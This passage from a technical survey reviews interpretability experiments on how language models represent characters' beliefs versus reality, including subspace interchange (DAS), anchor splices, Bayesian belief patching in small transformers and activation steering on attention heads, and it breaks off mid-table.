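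| Mask on neurons | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 63 (80) | 69 (82) |
| Mask on principal components | 52 (81) | 53 (74) | 64 (81) | 72 (83) |
| Mask on autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | 54 (70) | 55 (67) |
| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 43 (74) | 47 (72) |

DAS did best in every column. The mask on principal components, which is the closest to the one Prakash and colleagues used, did poorly on the colour questions, perhaps because the components were computed from only about 100 examples. It nearly matched DAS on the science questions in Llama. Whole-vector swaps had the lowest averages because they move the position and the answer together.

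A sparse autoencoder, a popular tool, is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept, but in this benchmark, masks on such features generally did no better than masks on ordinary neurons. Comparing the autoencoders with DAS is less fair, because DAS learns its directions from the causal model's predictions, whereas the autoencoders learned their features without reference to the task. Mueller and colleagues treat DAS as a target for unsupervised methods.

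DAS had limited success when Mueller and colleagues used it to look for the carried digit in two-digit addition, averaging 31% in Gemma and 54% in Llama. They judged the Gemma results to be at chance. Those models may not carry digits as people do, or they may represent the carried digit non-linearly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries using non-linear methods improved substantially on the benchmark's baselines, though a more flexible method can fit a wrong hypothesis more easily.

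*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu et al., 2024) tests whether a swap can change one fact about an entity without changing others. Suppose an experimenter swaps the subspace for "continent" from a text about Tokyo into one about Paris. The model should place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French. The benchmark measures how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, then averages the two rates. On prompts the model already answers correctly, a swap that did nothing would therefore score about 50%.

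In tests on Llama2-7B with cities, people and other items left out of the methods' training, whole-vector swaps scored 40.5%, sparse autoencoders 48.6%, masks on neurons 52.2% and DAS 56.5%. DAS again scored highest, but not far above a swap that did nothing. Part of the problem is that its ordinary loss rewards changing the intended fact but does not penalise changing others. Swapping the subspace that DAS found for a city's continent also changed the city's time zone 62% of the time. Larger subspaces generally made the intended change more reliable but disturbed more of the other facts, which is another reason to prefer the smallest rank that works.

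Huang and colleagues then added a second loss term that rewards leaving the other facts unchanged. This raised DAS's score to 60.1% on new items and from 57.3% to 65.6% on new sentence templates. Some pairs of facts, such as a city's country and its language, remained hard to separate. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, so the model may store these facts together.

Belief experiments need the same kind of test, because if DAS is trained only to change answers about what Anna believes, swapping the subspace it finds may also change answers about Ben's belief or the cup's real colour. The researcher has to ask those questions too, and score them separately from the questions about Anna, since a swap that does nothing would leave their answers unchanged and so pass.

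## Separating what is believed from whose view is asked for

Steele and colleagues swapped the subspace that controls answers about Anna's belief and found that answers about the cup's real colour changed too. They concluded that this subspace does not distinguish belief from reality. In their account, a value slot at the colour word holds the attributed value, whichever frame it belongs to, and a router at the question selects which frame to read from.

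Their names for locations vary between passages. "Value token" and "the token where a value gets attributed" both mean a colour word in the story. "Query position" usually means the last token of the question, but in their companion paper on paintings, dreams and other contexts it means a later mention of the object, as in "Consider the cup."

| Experiment | Token altered | What the swap should change |
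|---|---|---|
| Asserted and derived belief | The colour word that supplies the answer | The colour |
| Belief and reality | The colour word that supplies the answer | The colour |
| Reporting a colour and applying a rule | The colour word | The colour reported or the conclusion drawn |
| Anchor splice | The last token of the question | The frame |
| Transfer across contexts | A later mention of the object | The context whose colour the model gives |

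All five experiments use DAS to learn a subspace on one kind of question. Most of them then apply it unchanged to another kind and measure the cross-transfer. If $s_{A \to B}$ is the share of answers to questions of type $B$ that change when the experimenter swaps a subspace trained on type $A$, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is the share for a random subspace of the same size, then:

$$\text{cross-transfer} = \frac{s_{A \to B} - s_{\text{rand}}}{s_{A \to A} - s_{\text{rand}}}$$

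Suppose a subspace trained on belief questions changes 95% of belief answers and 80% of reality answers, and a random subspace changes 5% of each. The cross-transfer is (80 − 5)/(95 − 5), or 0.83. A score of 0 means the subspace does no better than a random one on reality questions, and 1 means it works as well on them as on belief questions.

### Stated and inferred beliefs

A text can state Anna's belief outright or leave the model to infer it from what she saw. If the model handled these asserted and derived beliefs separately, a subspace trained on one should have little effect on the other. In Qwen2.5-14B, the cross-transfer was 0.74 from asserted to derived belief and 0.79 from derived to asserted. The two subspaces shared about three directions.

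The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B was less symmetric, with scores of 0.47 from asserted to derived and 0.89 from derived to asserted. Steele and colleagues suggest that tuning enlarges the step that works out what a character saw. But an instruction-tuned OLMo-2 model of the same size showed almost no asymmetry, so the effect may be specific to Qwen. Each model was tested on only 72 items, too few for small differences to mean much.

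Their edits to the text support the idea of an extra step. Changing whom the character saw flipped about 99% of derived beliefs in two sizes of Qwen2.5 and in Mistral-7B, while adding a sentence about visibility rarely changed asserted beliefs. The two cases are not fully comparable, because the asserted text names only one colour, and the model has little else to answer unless the added sentence introduces another.

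In a harder version, GPT-4o mini, a commercial model, was given a stated belief and then a conflicting event. If the character saw someone repaint the cup, the model gave the new colour in 91% of 80 cases. If the character did not see it, the model kept the stated colour in 84%. When the text restated the belief after the visible repainting, the model always gave the stated colour. Repeating the latest colour would fail when the character did not see the repainting, and always preferring what the character saw would fail after the restatement. However, the researchers had no access to this model's activations and have not repeated the test on the models whose activations they altered.

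### Belief and reality at the colour word

The text in the main test gave both a believed colour and a real one, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models answered questions about both colours well, so they clearly distinguished the two, but the subspaces at the colour words did not separate the believed colour from the real one.

| Model | Correct about belief | Correct about reality | Cross-transfer |
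|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98% | 100% | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 97% | 0.89 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 90% | 97% | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 93% | 99% | 0.92 |

The random-subspace floor was about 0.03. In Qwen2.5-7B, cross-transfer stayed between 0.80 and 0.97 at five layers, from a quarter to three quarters of the way through the network. Replacing colours with materials gave 0.94 in the 14B model.

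Yet the probe on these same words identified the frame perfectly in layers 1 to 28. The two results are compatible, because a vector can hold the colour along some directions and the frame along others. As a simplified example, suppose a vector has two numbers, the first for the colour (1 for blue, −1 for red) and the second for the frame (1 for belief, −1 for reality). In a belief clause, "blue" is then (1, 1) and "red" is (−1, 1). A probe can read the frame from the second number, while swapping the first changes the colour but not the frame.

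The design of the search also matters. The formula for a subspace swap can be written as:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_o + P\,(h_c - h_o)$$

An interchange intervention has an effect only where the two runs differ. If both texts in a training pair have the colour word in a belief clause, the frame is the same in both, so the intervention does not change it. Training DAS on such pairs therefore provides no incentive to include the frame direction and no information about what it does. The experiment thus shows that one subspace controls the colour for both frames, but not that the network ignores the frame information at the colour word. Steele and colleagues claim only that the value slot is not the component that selects the frame.

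The network may well need that information. To answer a question about Anna, the last token has to retrieve "blue" rather than "red", and a label at each colour word would help it find the right one. Alternatively, the information may have only limited uses. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that language models represent the entity they are reading about and the previous entity along largely orthogonal directions, and that the models it tested could make only limited use of information about the previous entity.

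### Is the value slot just the colour word?

A simpler explanation for the shared subspace is that it encodes which word is present. The vector at "blue" has to represent the word "blue" somehow. If DAS has only found the directions that distinguish "blue" from "green", swapping them is much like editing the word, which would change any answer that depends on it. We would then expect high cross-transfer between belief and reality.

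The size of the shared core fits this explanation. The tests used four colours, and the differences among four points span at most three dimensions. A plain code for four colours would therefore need no more than three dimensions, which is the number the belief and reality subspaces shared.

In a derived-belief item, the sentence about whom Carol sees comes after the descriptions of both painters' actions. The vector at "blue" can therefore record that Anna painted the cup blue, but not that Carol believes it is blue. Steele and colleagues describe the model as writing an inferred belief into the slot, but that cannot happen at "blue", because the model can only infer the belief at the visibility sentence or later.

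A few results point the other way. The companion paper trained subspaces on asserted and derived values in several contexts, including beliefs and paintings. In Qwen2.5-14B, cross-transfer between contexts averaged 0.88 when both values were asserted or both derived, but 0.72 when one was asserted and the other derived. A subspace trained on derived beliefs controlled derived values in paintings almost completely, at 0.996. If the subspaces encoded only the colour word, transfer should not depend on how the model arrived at the value. But this result comes from a single model, and DAS may pick up other differences between the two kinds of text.

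The identity of the colour word probably explains most of the effect. This weakens the case for a special slot, but not the claim that the model separates belief from reality elsewhere, since we wouldn't expect the word "blue" itself to indicate whose view it expresses.

Two experiments would help to determine whether the "value slot" encodes a believed colour or only the identity of the colour word. One is to train a subspace on colour words unrelated to the cup, such as the text on a nearby sign, and use it to change beliefs about the cup. If it worked as well as the original subspace, the "value slot" would encode only the word's identity. The other is to use more colours. A code for word identity should then tend to need more directions, although a model could still fit eight colours into three dimensions.

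### Reporting a colour and reasoning from it

If the subspace held all of the model's information about the colour, changing it should also change any conclusion that depends on the colour. Steele and colleagues tested this with a sorting rule that sends blue and green items to Anna and red and brown items to Ben. They trained one subspace to change the colour in Qwen2.5-3B's answers and another to change the recipient.

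| Subspace trained on | Change in reported colour, Qwen | Change in recipient, Qwen | Change in reported colour, Falcon3 | Change in recipient, Falcon3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported colour | 100% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| Recipient | 32% | 100% | 29% | 100% |

Swapping the first subspace in Qwen made the model report a new colour, but it still chose the recipient for the old one. The separation was much weaker in Falcon3-3B, where the same kind of swap changed the recipient about half the time. Pythia-2.8b could not apply the rule, so its results are uninformative. The Qwen figures come from a single training run with 240 test items.

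This result counts against the simplest version of the colour-word explanation, in which one set of directions supplies every later use of the word. But it does not show that the model holds two separate versions of the colour. The model may have worked out the recipient before the layer where the colour was swapped, so the swap came too late to affect it. If the rule comes before the colour in the prompt, the colour word's vector could also already hold "goes to Anna". The second subspace would then contain the conclusion rather than a colour the model reasons from.

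A swap that changes the model's answer about what Anna thinks may not change its prediction of what she will do. An experimenter who wants to claim that the swap altered the model's representation of her belief should therefore test both the answer and the prediction.

### Changing the frame without supplying the answer

The colour word did not account for the separation between belief and reality, so Steele and colleagues looked at the end of the question. A swap there might change the frame or just copy the answer word. If the counterfactual text says that Anna believes the cup is blue, the altered model could answer "blue" for either reason.

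Their solution was to take the activations from a text about a different object in a different colour, which they call an anchor. Suppose the original text says that Anna believes the cup is blue and that it is really red. The question does not specify a frame, so the model usually gives the real colour. The anchor says that someone believes a bowl is green. The researchers copy part of the vector from the anchor into the last token of the original question. The possible answers now have different meanings:

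| Answer after the swap | What the copied activations did |
|---|---|
| Red | Had no effect |
| Blue | Switched the frame, so the model read Anna's belief from the original text |
| Green | Inserted the anchor's colour |

The answer was blue in every case. The reverse experiment used an anchor about reality and a question the model would normally answer with the believed colour, and it always produced the real colour. Neither experiment produced the anchor's colour in any of the models, with 90 test items for each. The predicted colour had a probability of about 0.99.

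Training rewarded this outcome, so the anchor's colour is absent partly because of the search. More importantly, a small subspace can switch the frame on new items while leaving both colours where they are. Removing the router's directions from an ordinary run also disrupted the corresponding answers, although a secondary check on the splice failed.

The belief router and the reality router were different subspaces. Applying either one to the other's task achieved at most 0.16 of the full effect in the main results and at most 0.28 in further Qwen runs. Both figures are under 0.30, the researchers' limit for calling the routers separate. They set that limit before testing the other model families, but not before the first Qwen experiments.

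The geometry is consistent with this. The closest pair of directions in the two subspaces had a cosine between 0.19 and 0.28, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. If each router has eight directions, like the random control, the closest pair from two random subspaces of that size in Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.09. The routers therefore overlap only slightly more than chance would predict.

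Finding two routers is still a little odd, since a single switch between belief and reality would seem to be enough. One possible reason is that the two experiments started from different questions, one normally answered with the real colour and the other with the believed colour. Each search could have found the directions needed to override its own starting question. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", so the wording of the belief verb does not explain the effect there.

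These experiments also don't test whether the copied state specifies who holds the belief. With only one believer in the text, the state might represent "Anna's belief", "any belief" or "the colour that is not the real one". A text in which Anna thinks the cup is blue, Ben thinks it is green and the cup is actually red would distinguish these possibilities. If the router encodes the holder as well as the frame, copying from an anchor about Ben's belief should produce green.

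### Beliefs about beliefs

Questions about what Anna thinks Ben thinks give some evidence on this point. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a subspace trained on ordinary beliefs had a cross-transfer of 0.90 to second-order beliefs, and one trained on second-order beliefs had a cross-transfer of 1.00 to ordinary beliefs. Steele and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses the same value slot for both. But the right answer in these items is always Ben's own belief, so the same colour word supplies both answers, and the colour-word explanation would also predict high transfer.

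The router test was more demanding. It used the deception stories, in which Ben's belief differs from what Anna thinks he believes, and was run only on the base model of Qwen2.5-14B. The router for Anna's view of Ben's belief had no effect on questions about Ben's belief, and the router for Ben's belief had no effect on questions about Anna's view of it. The copied state must therefore contain more than a general signal for "belief, not reality". It may represent whose view the question asks for, or how many levels of belief the question contains.

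The same pattern held for other combinations in the companion paper. For "Anna used to believe the cup was blue", the router for each belief, past or present, worked only on questions about that belief, in two sizes of Qwen2.5 and in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. At the colour word, cross-transfer between past and present belief was about 0.90 in the 14B Qwen model. Results for a painting inside a belief were similar in three model families.

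Models failed on one combination even before any swap. When told that Anna believes the cup is red but might believe it is blue, they tended to answer red both for what she believes and for what she might believe. The researchers caution that even where the swaps worked, their method cannot show how the model builds a combined router. Training against Anna's present belief isolates whatever makes her past belief different, so it would find a separate subspace whether or not the model assembles "past" and "belief" from reusable parts.

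### Do other contexts work the same way?

A painting, a memory or a hypothetical can also give an object a colour it does not have. Formal theories of meaning usually treat these contexts separately. They single out belief because replacing a name with another name for the same thing can make a true report of a belief false. For example, someone can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is, even though both are Venus. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier proposed instead that all such contexts are mental spaces, which people build and keep track of using the same general operation.

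Steele and colleagues tested whether language models have a shared mechanism of this kind. They trained a subspace to control the colour in one context, such as "if things were different, the flower would be white", and then applied it to other contexts, such as what Alice believes or what colour the flower was yesterday. They decided beforehand to count a cross-transfer of 0.7 as a shared mechanism.

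| Model | Answers changed in the training context | Answers changed in other contexts | Cross-transfer (range over three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81–85% | 0.73 (0.67–0.78) |
| Pythia-2.8b | 100% | 92% | 0.89 (0.88–0.89) |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79–84% | 0.71 (0.66–0.74) |

All three averages meet the 0.7 threshold, but only Pythia's range stays above it. In Qwen, random subspaces of the same size changed far fewer answers, so sharing is substantial whatever the exact threshold. Subspaces trained on the past also controlled 81% to 90% of answers about the future, which was absent from their training. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well.

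These swaps covered beliefs, fiction, time, hypotheticals and possibilities. The evidence for reported speech is weaker and comes from probes. A probe that distinguishes one context from reality worked better on closely related contexts (0.89 to 0.92) than on more distant ones (0.53 to 0.76). Beliefs and reported speech were among the closely related pairs. This suggests that models represent "Anna said" and "Anna believes" similarly, but not that the same subspace controls the answers.

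The probe results also showed no special boundary around belief, which was no further from hypotheticals than from other contexts. The researchers see this as support for Fauconnier. But their texts did not include the cases that make belief special in formal theories, such as a person who believes something about the morning star but not about the evening star, although both are Venus. A model could therefore share this mechanism across contexts and still treat beliefs differently when two names refer to the same thing.

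Beliefs and paintings could also share a subspace without sharing a signal. The subspace might have one setting for beliefs and another for paintings, or it might only distinguish the real colour from the other one. Each text had only one alternative to the real colour, so both possibilities would produce the same answers. Steele and colleagues leave open whether the basic contexts have separate routers. A text with a real colour, a believed colour and a painted colour would show whether a state copied from a belief context makes the model answer with the believed colour or only steers it away from the real one.

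### Is the router a lookback pointer?

The anchor splice resembles Prakash and colleagues' swap at the last token, which changed "coffee" to "beer". In both studies, the copied state seems to indicate where to look rather than what to answer, so the router might be the pointer in a lookback.

The router cannot be a pointer based only on order. The belief and reality clauses came in random order, so a copied instruction to fetch "the first colour" would find the believed colour only about half the time, but the router succeeded every time. If the router is a pointer, it must carry information about the frame, which the lookback experiments on CausalToM never varied.

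The companion paper provides some support for retrieval. When a text described two objects, a probe at a later mention of one could read that object's colours only slightly better than the other's, and this advantage disappeared within about 16 filler sentences. The model apparently goes back to the text for each object's colours when they are needed, rather than carrying a lasting record of them forward.

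Another result is harder to explain with a pointer alone. Steele and colleagues estimated how much each attention head directly raised the score of each colour. In every model, none of the eight heads that contributed most to the painted colour were among the top eight for the real one. A pointer would most naturally make the same heads attend to a different position, so this result suggests that the router might instead activate one group of heads and suppress another. The two mechanisms could also work together, with a pointer finding the colour and different heads passing it on.

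The most direct test would copy the router's state into the last token but let it change only the attention heads' queries in that layer, which help determine which earlier tokens the last token attends to. If the answer still switched from red to blue, and attention moved from "red" to "blue" in the story, the router would be acting as a pointer. If the answer stayed red, the router would probably be working in some other way.

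Prakash and colleagues measured how strongly each head's query weights respond to the subspace they had found for the answer pointer, and the strongest responses were in later layers. The same calculation for the router would identify likely heads to examine, though a strong response would not prove that a head uses the information.

A second test would exchange the frame information that the probe found at the two colour words, leaving the colours themselves in place. For a question about Anna's belief, the two explanations predict:

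| Intervention | Router is a pointer to the frame label | Router selects heads without using the label |
|---|---|---|
| None | Blue | Blue |
| Switch the router to reality | Red | Red |
| Exchange the labels at "blue" and "red" | Red | Blue |
| Do both | Blue | Red |

The last row is the most useful, for the same reason as Feng and Steinhardt's double exchange of binding IDs. If the answer didn't change in the third row, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might store the label it uses at another word in the clause.

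## Belief interventions in small transformers and on attention heads

The causal models for stories predict which word a swap should produce, but not the probability the network should assign to it. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) could calculate that probability in *Beliefs in Feedback*, where they trained small transformers on symbols exchanged by simulated agents. They had written the rules that generate the symbols, so they could work out the ideal belief at every step and the exact prediction that follows from it.

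### Two agents in a loop

Each agent is a machine with a hidden state. At every step it receives a symbol, emits a symbol and may change its state, with fixed probabilities for each emission and state change. In the main experiment, each agent's output is the other's input. Agent T has three hidden states and three symbols, and agent U has two of each. The transformer is trained to predict the next pair of symbols from the earlier pairs, without access to the hidden states.

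A "belief" here is the probability distribution that an ideal observer would assign to an agent's hidden state after seeing the symbols so far. The observer holds this belief about the agent, whereas Sally's belief is held by a character.

Suppose T is equally likely to be in any of its states. Under one of its two rules, it stays in the same state with probability 0.90, then emits the matching symbol with probability 0.85. If it emits the first symbol, Bayes' rule gives the belief (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If it emits that symbol again under the same rule, the probability of the first state rises to about 0.97. But the symbol that T receives from U selects the rule, and under the other rule the first observation gives only (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). The observer therefore has to track both agents to track either one.

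Ehrlich and colleagues proved that if the agents start independently, the observer's belief splits into one part for each agent, with U's part also covering U's next symbol. Storing the parts separately takes 5 dimensions here, compared with 11 for the combined distribution. In a trained transformer with four layers and a 120-dimensional residual stream, linear probes recovered both parts from the last layer with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992.

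### Patching one belief and leaving the other

To test whether the network uses these beliefs, the researchers changed one at a time:

1. Run the network on 1,024 sequences, save the residual stream $h$ after the last layer, and compute the exact beliefs $b_T$ and $b_U$.
2. Fit the equation $h \approx c + E_T b_T + E_U b_U$. The matrices $E_T$ and $E_U$ describe how the residual stream changes with each belief.
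3. Take a new belief about T, $b'_T$, from the same position in another sequence.
4. Add $E_T(b'_T - b_T)$ to the residual stream at the last token.
5. Compare the network's output with the exact Bayesian prediction for $b'_T$ and the unchanged $b_U$.

The second step predicts activations from beliefs, the reverse of what a probe does. This choice was crucial because the probes sometimes used minor directions that varied with the belief but had little effect on the output. The procedure resembles a subspace interchange, except that it applies the change predicted by the fitted equation instead of copying recorded activations.

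The researchers measured distance from the Bayesian prediction $H_1$ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad \text{closed gap} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{edited}} \,\|\, H_1)}{\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, H_1)}$$

The share of the gap closed is 1 when the edited output matches the prediction exactly, 0 when the edit did not help, and negative when it made the match worse. Patching closed about 98% of the gap for both agents. The researchers left out cases in which the old and new beliefs imply almost the same prediction, since those could not show whether the patch had worked.

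This is strong evidence that the subspaces hold separate variables, because the output has to reflect one new belief and one old one. But only a normalisation and the output step follow the patch, so the experiment shows how the network turns a belief into a prediction, not whether it would update the patched belief as new symbols arrive.

### What exact beliefs make possible

The researchers also patched in mixtures of the old and new beliefs:

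$$b_T(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,b_T + \lambda\,b'_T$$

For example, an equal mixture of (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) and (0.075, 0.85, 0.075) is (0.4625, 0.4625, 0.075). The network's output followed the Bayesian prediction for the mixture, and the patch closed 81% to 99% of the gap at every strength. For equal mixtures, the output was 16 to 56 times farther from the nearer of the two unmixed predictions than from the correct one. A network that had memorised responses to familiar beliefs might have jumped from one answer to the other.

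Most of these mixtures never arise from a real sequence, but Bayes' rule still gives an exact expectation for each one. In the story experiments, the causal model gives meaning only to states copied from real runs, so an experimenter who wrote in half of one belief and half of another would not know what answer to expect. Bayes' rule also shows how far the network was from ideal before the edit, which helps separate the network's own errors from those the edit introduces.

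Comparison with the exact target also exposed a failure that an experimenter could have mistaken for success by checking only whether the output changed. The simple nonunifilar source, a type of agent, has two hidden states and emits one of its symbols only when it resets. In one loop with a three-state agent, patching closed 90% of the gap for the source and 74% for its partner. With the roles reversed, the scores were 69% and −41%. Removing the part of the patch that overlapped with the source's encoding raised the negative score to 14%, so the original patch had been disturbing the belief it was meant to leave alone. But other loops had similar overlaps and worked well, and Ehrlich and colleagues do not know why these two failed.

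Exact beliefs are also available for some tasks that larger models can do, though the results are less clear. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies versions of Gemma-2 9B that recommend flights to a user whose preferences they must infer from earlier choices. A version trained on an ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations agreed with that assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for a version trained on the user's true choices. Writing a chosen belief about the user into the first model partly redirected its recommendations, but no single token or layer accounted for the effect. Moving beliefs from the first model into the second improved the second, but not to the level of the first.

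### Changing an answer without writing a value

Most interventions on attention heads use steering rather than interchange. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes steering, which looks for a direction that changes behaviour, from methods that find where a network represents information. Steering adds the same vector to every text's activations, $h_{\text{new}} = h_o + \alpha v$, whereas an interchange adds $P(h_c - h_o)$, which depends on the two runs. A fixed vector cannot supply "oat milk" in one story and "beer" in another. At most it could set something the stories share, such as a switch between a character's view and the facts. It could also just make one kind of answer more likely.

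In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) devised a test to distinguish these possibilities. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to read a series of moves and write the current state after each one. They then changed the activations that encoded one part of the state, without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% when they edited random subspaces of the same size. When they kept the edit but changed the next move, the result usually changed to match. The edit had therefore changed the state the model computed from, rather than directly setting its answer.

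In one version of the task, a steering vector also produced the intended next state 64% of the time, but at most 13% of its squared length lay in the subspace that held the state. Shih and colleagues then tested steering on two ordinary tasks, changing verbs to the past tense and translating English into Spanish. The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical difference between the model's natural states, and vectors of natural size had little effect. Steering worked without recreating the state that the model normally uses at that layer, although later layers might still have converted the altered activations into something more natural.

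An edit should be judged by whether it specifies a value and whether later computation uses that value correctly, not by whether it adds a vector. Shih and colleagues' successful edit added a vector, as did the patches to beliefs about T and U. To test an edit to a belief, an experimenter could change the colour Anna believes a cup to be from blue to green, then vary a rule about what she does with cups of each colour. If the edit wrote in a belief, her predicted action should change with the rule.

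### Beliefs of self and others

Zhu and colleagues raised Mistral's false-belief score from 33% to 66% by adding a fixed direction to the output of selected attention heads while the model answered. They selected the heads whose probes were most accurate, and did not write in a particular belief. The most effective direction pointed towards "true for the protagonist, false for the oracle", where the protagonist is the main character and the oracle is an observer who knows everything.

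Each BigToM story has one version in which the character sees the change (true belief) and one in which she does not (false belief). "Both" is the percentage of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly.

| Direction added | Mistral: true belief | False belief | Both | DeepSeek: true belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
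| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Away from the oracle's view | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| True for protagonist, false for oracle | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The last direction describes a situation that exists only when the character is mistaken, so it should favour the false-belief answer even in stories where she saw everything. That bias could explain the whole result in DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, where false-belief accuracy rose and true-belief accuracy fell, but the share of stories with both answers right was no higher than with a random direction. Mistral's results are better evidence because the model got both answers right much more often.

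The directions also had some effect on a second type of question. When Zhu and colleagues applied them to questions about what the character would do next, Mistral's false-belief accuracy rose from 30% to 40%, compared with 31% for a random direction. The directions could work by weakening the model's tendency to answer from the facts, so the experiment does not locate a variable for what the character believes.

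### Steering models that watch videos

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, used a similar method on models that take both video and text. Their dataset, GridToM, shows coloured triangles moving between rooms. The yellow triangle sees the white one enter the red room, and yellow then goes into the green room. White moves to the purple room while yellow's door is either open or closed. The question is where yellow thinks white is. The correct answer is the purple room if the door was open and the red room if it was closed.

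They trained a probe on every head of two 7-billion-parameter models and pushed the most sensitive heads towards the correct protagonist's view. These are the percentage scores before and after:

| Model | Door open | Door closed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-Video | 53.2 → 63.8 | 42.8 → 51.6 | 0.8 → 22.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 26.6 → 60.4 | 97.0 → 97.4 | 23.6 → 31.2 |

LLaVA's rate of getting both versions right rose from 0.8% to 22.0%, which is still below the 25% expected from independent guesses. The original score was so low because the model nearly always named the same room whether the door was open or closed. Qwen's new scores are inconsistent, possibly because they come from different steering settings. If it answered 60.4% of one version and 97.4% of the other correctly, it must have got both right in at least 57.8% of the pairs, not 31.2%.

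Steering towards the all-knowing observer's view had a smaller effect, which suggests that the direction matters, but the main results do not include a random direction for comparison. For the closed-door stories, the probes' correct examples used video from yellow's viewpoint, with everything behind the door hidden, while the incorrect ones showed the whole scene. A probe could therefore separate them by detecting the hidden area, which is an easier cue than belief. Li and colleagues show that these heads can influence the answers, but not that they represent yellow's belief.

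### Separate heads for belief and reality

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system that plans and runs its own interpretability experiments. In one study, the system looked for attention heads that handle three kinds of question about texts such as "James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles."

- **World Knowledge** asks where the final is held without mentioning James.
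- **Personal Belief** mentions James's belief and then asks where the final is held in reality. The correct answer is New Jersey.
- **Attributed Belief** asks where James thinks it is held. The correct answer is Los Angeles.

"Personal Belief" is a confusing label because it refers to the model's own answer about the facts, not James's belief. The contrast between the last two matches Steele and colleagues' contrast between reality and belief, except that here the true answer comes from the model's training rather than from the text.

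The system ranked heads by how sensitive the correct answers were to small changes in their weights, and excluded those that mattered most for World Knowledge. It then set the outputs of the chosen heads to zero. In Pythia-1B, one head in layer 4 mattered most for Attributed Belief and three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 for Personal Belief. The model always chose between the true answer and the believed one, so its accuracy scores also show how often it gave James's answer:

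| Heads set to zero | James's answer to the belief question | James's answer to the reality question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 22% | 64 points |
| Attributed Belief head | 34% | 29% | 5 points |
| Personal Belief heads | 100% | 79% | 21 points |

Without the Attributed Belief head, the model answered the two questions almost identically, as if it no longer distinguished which view each question was about. Without the other three, it usually gave James's answer to both, so those heads seem to shift the output towards the remembered fact and away from the text. Neither pattern suggests that a head stores James's belief.

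The system used good controls, comparing each result with 20 random sets of heads and 20 random sets of weights and checking that the model could still predict ordinary text. These tests locate heads that the model needs much more for one question than for the other, but removing a head cannot show what information it carries. Copying the head's output from a belief question into a reality question, using a text about a different city, would show whether it carries the choice of view or the name of the city.

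The separation is also less clear in other models. Attributed Belief depended mainly on one head in seven of the eight open models tested, but Personal Belief involved 25 heads in Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B. In Pythia-410M, the system could not cleanly localise Attributed Belief.

The system then amplified the heads instead of removing them, using a separate probe to classify each question and select the matching heads. This raised accuracy on new facts by 15.3 percentage points in Pythia-410M, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B. The largest gain was in the model without a clean localisation, so the improvement is poor evidence that the heads are where the model handles belief. The probe also did much of the model's task by identifying which view each question required.

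## When a subspace patch creates the effect it seems to reveal

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping a learned subspace can work by a route that the network does not normally use. Such a swap seems to give better evidence than removing attention heads because it produces the answer that the causal model predicted, but the search for the subspace may have created the variable that it seems to find.

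### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Swapping along one direction can change the answer only if the two runs have different values along that direction and later layers respond when the value changes. A direction can meet both conditions without carrying information that the network uses, because one part of it may differ between the runs while a different part affects later layers.

A disconnected direction varies with the input but cannot affect the output, because nothing later in the network reads it. A dormant direction could affect the output, but it barely varies on normal inputs. Swapping either one alone does nothing. Now suppose an experimenter swaps the direction halfway between them:

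$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disc}} + v_{\text{dorm}})$$

The two runs have the same value along $v_{\text{dorm}}$, so the formula for a subspace swap becomes:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_o + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(v_{\text{disc}} \cdot (h_c - h_o)\big)\,(v_{\text{disc}} + v_{\text{dorm}})$$

When the patched direction mixes the disconnected and dormant directions equally, the swap takes the difference along the disconnected direction and adds half of it along each. Only the change along the dormant direction affects later layers. If the patched direction is at an angle $\alpha$ from the disconnected one, this change is proportional to $\cos\alpha \sin\alpha$, which peaks at 45 degrees, so an equal mixture has the largest effect.

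Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that outputs whatever number it receives. An input $x$ produces the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$, and the output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$. The first entry is disconnected because its weight is 0, and the second is dormant because it is always 0. The third entry carries the number to the output. This is what happens when an experimenter copies from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$:

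| What is swapped | Hidden state | Output |
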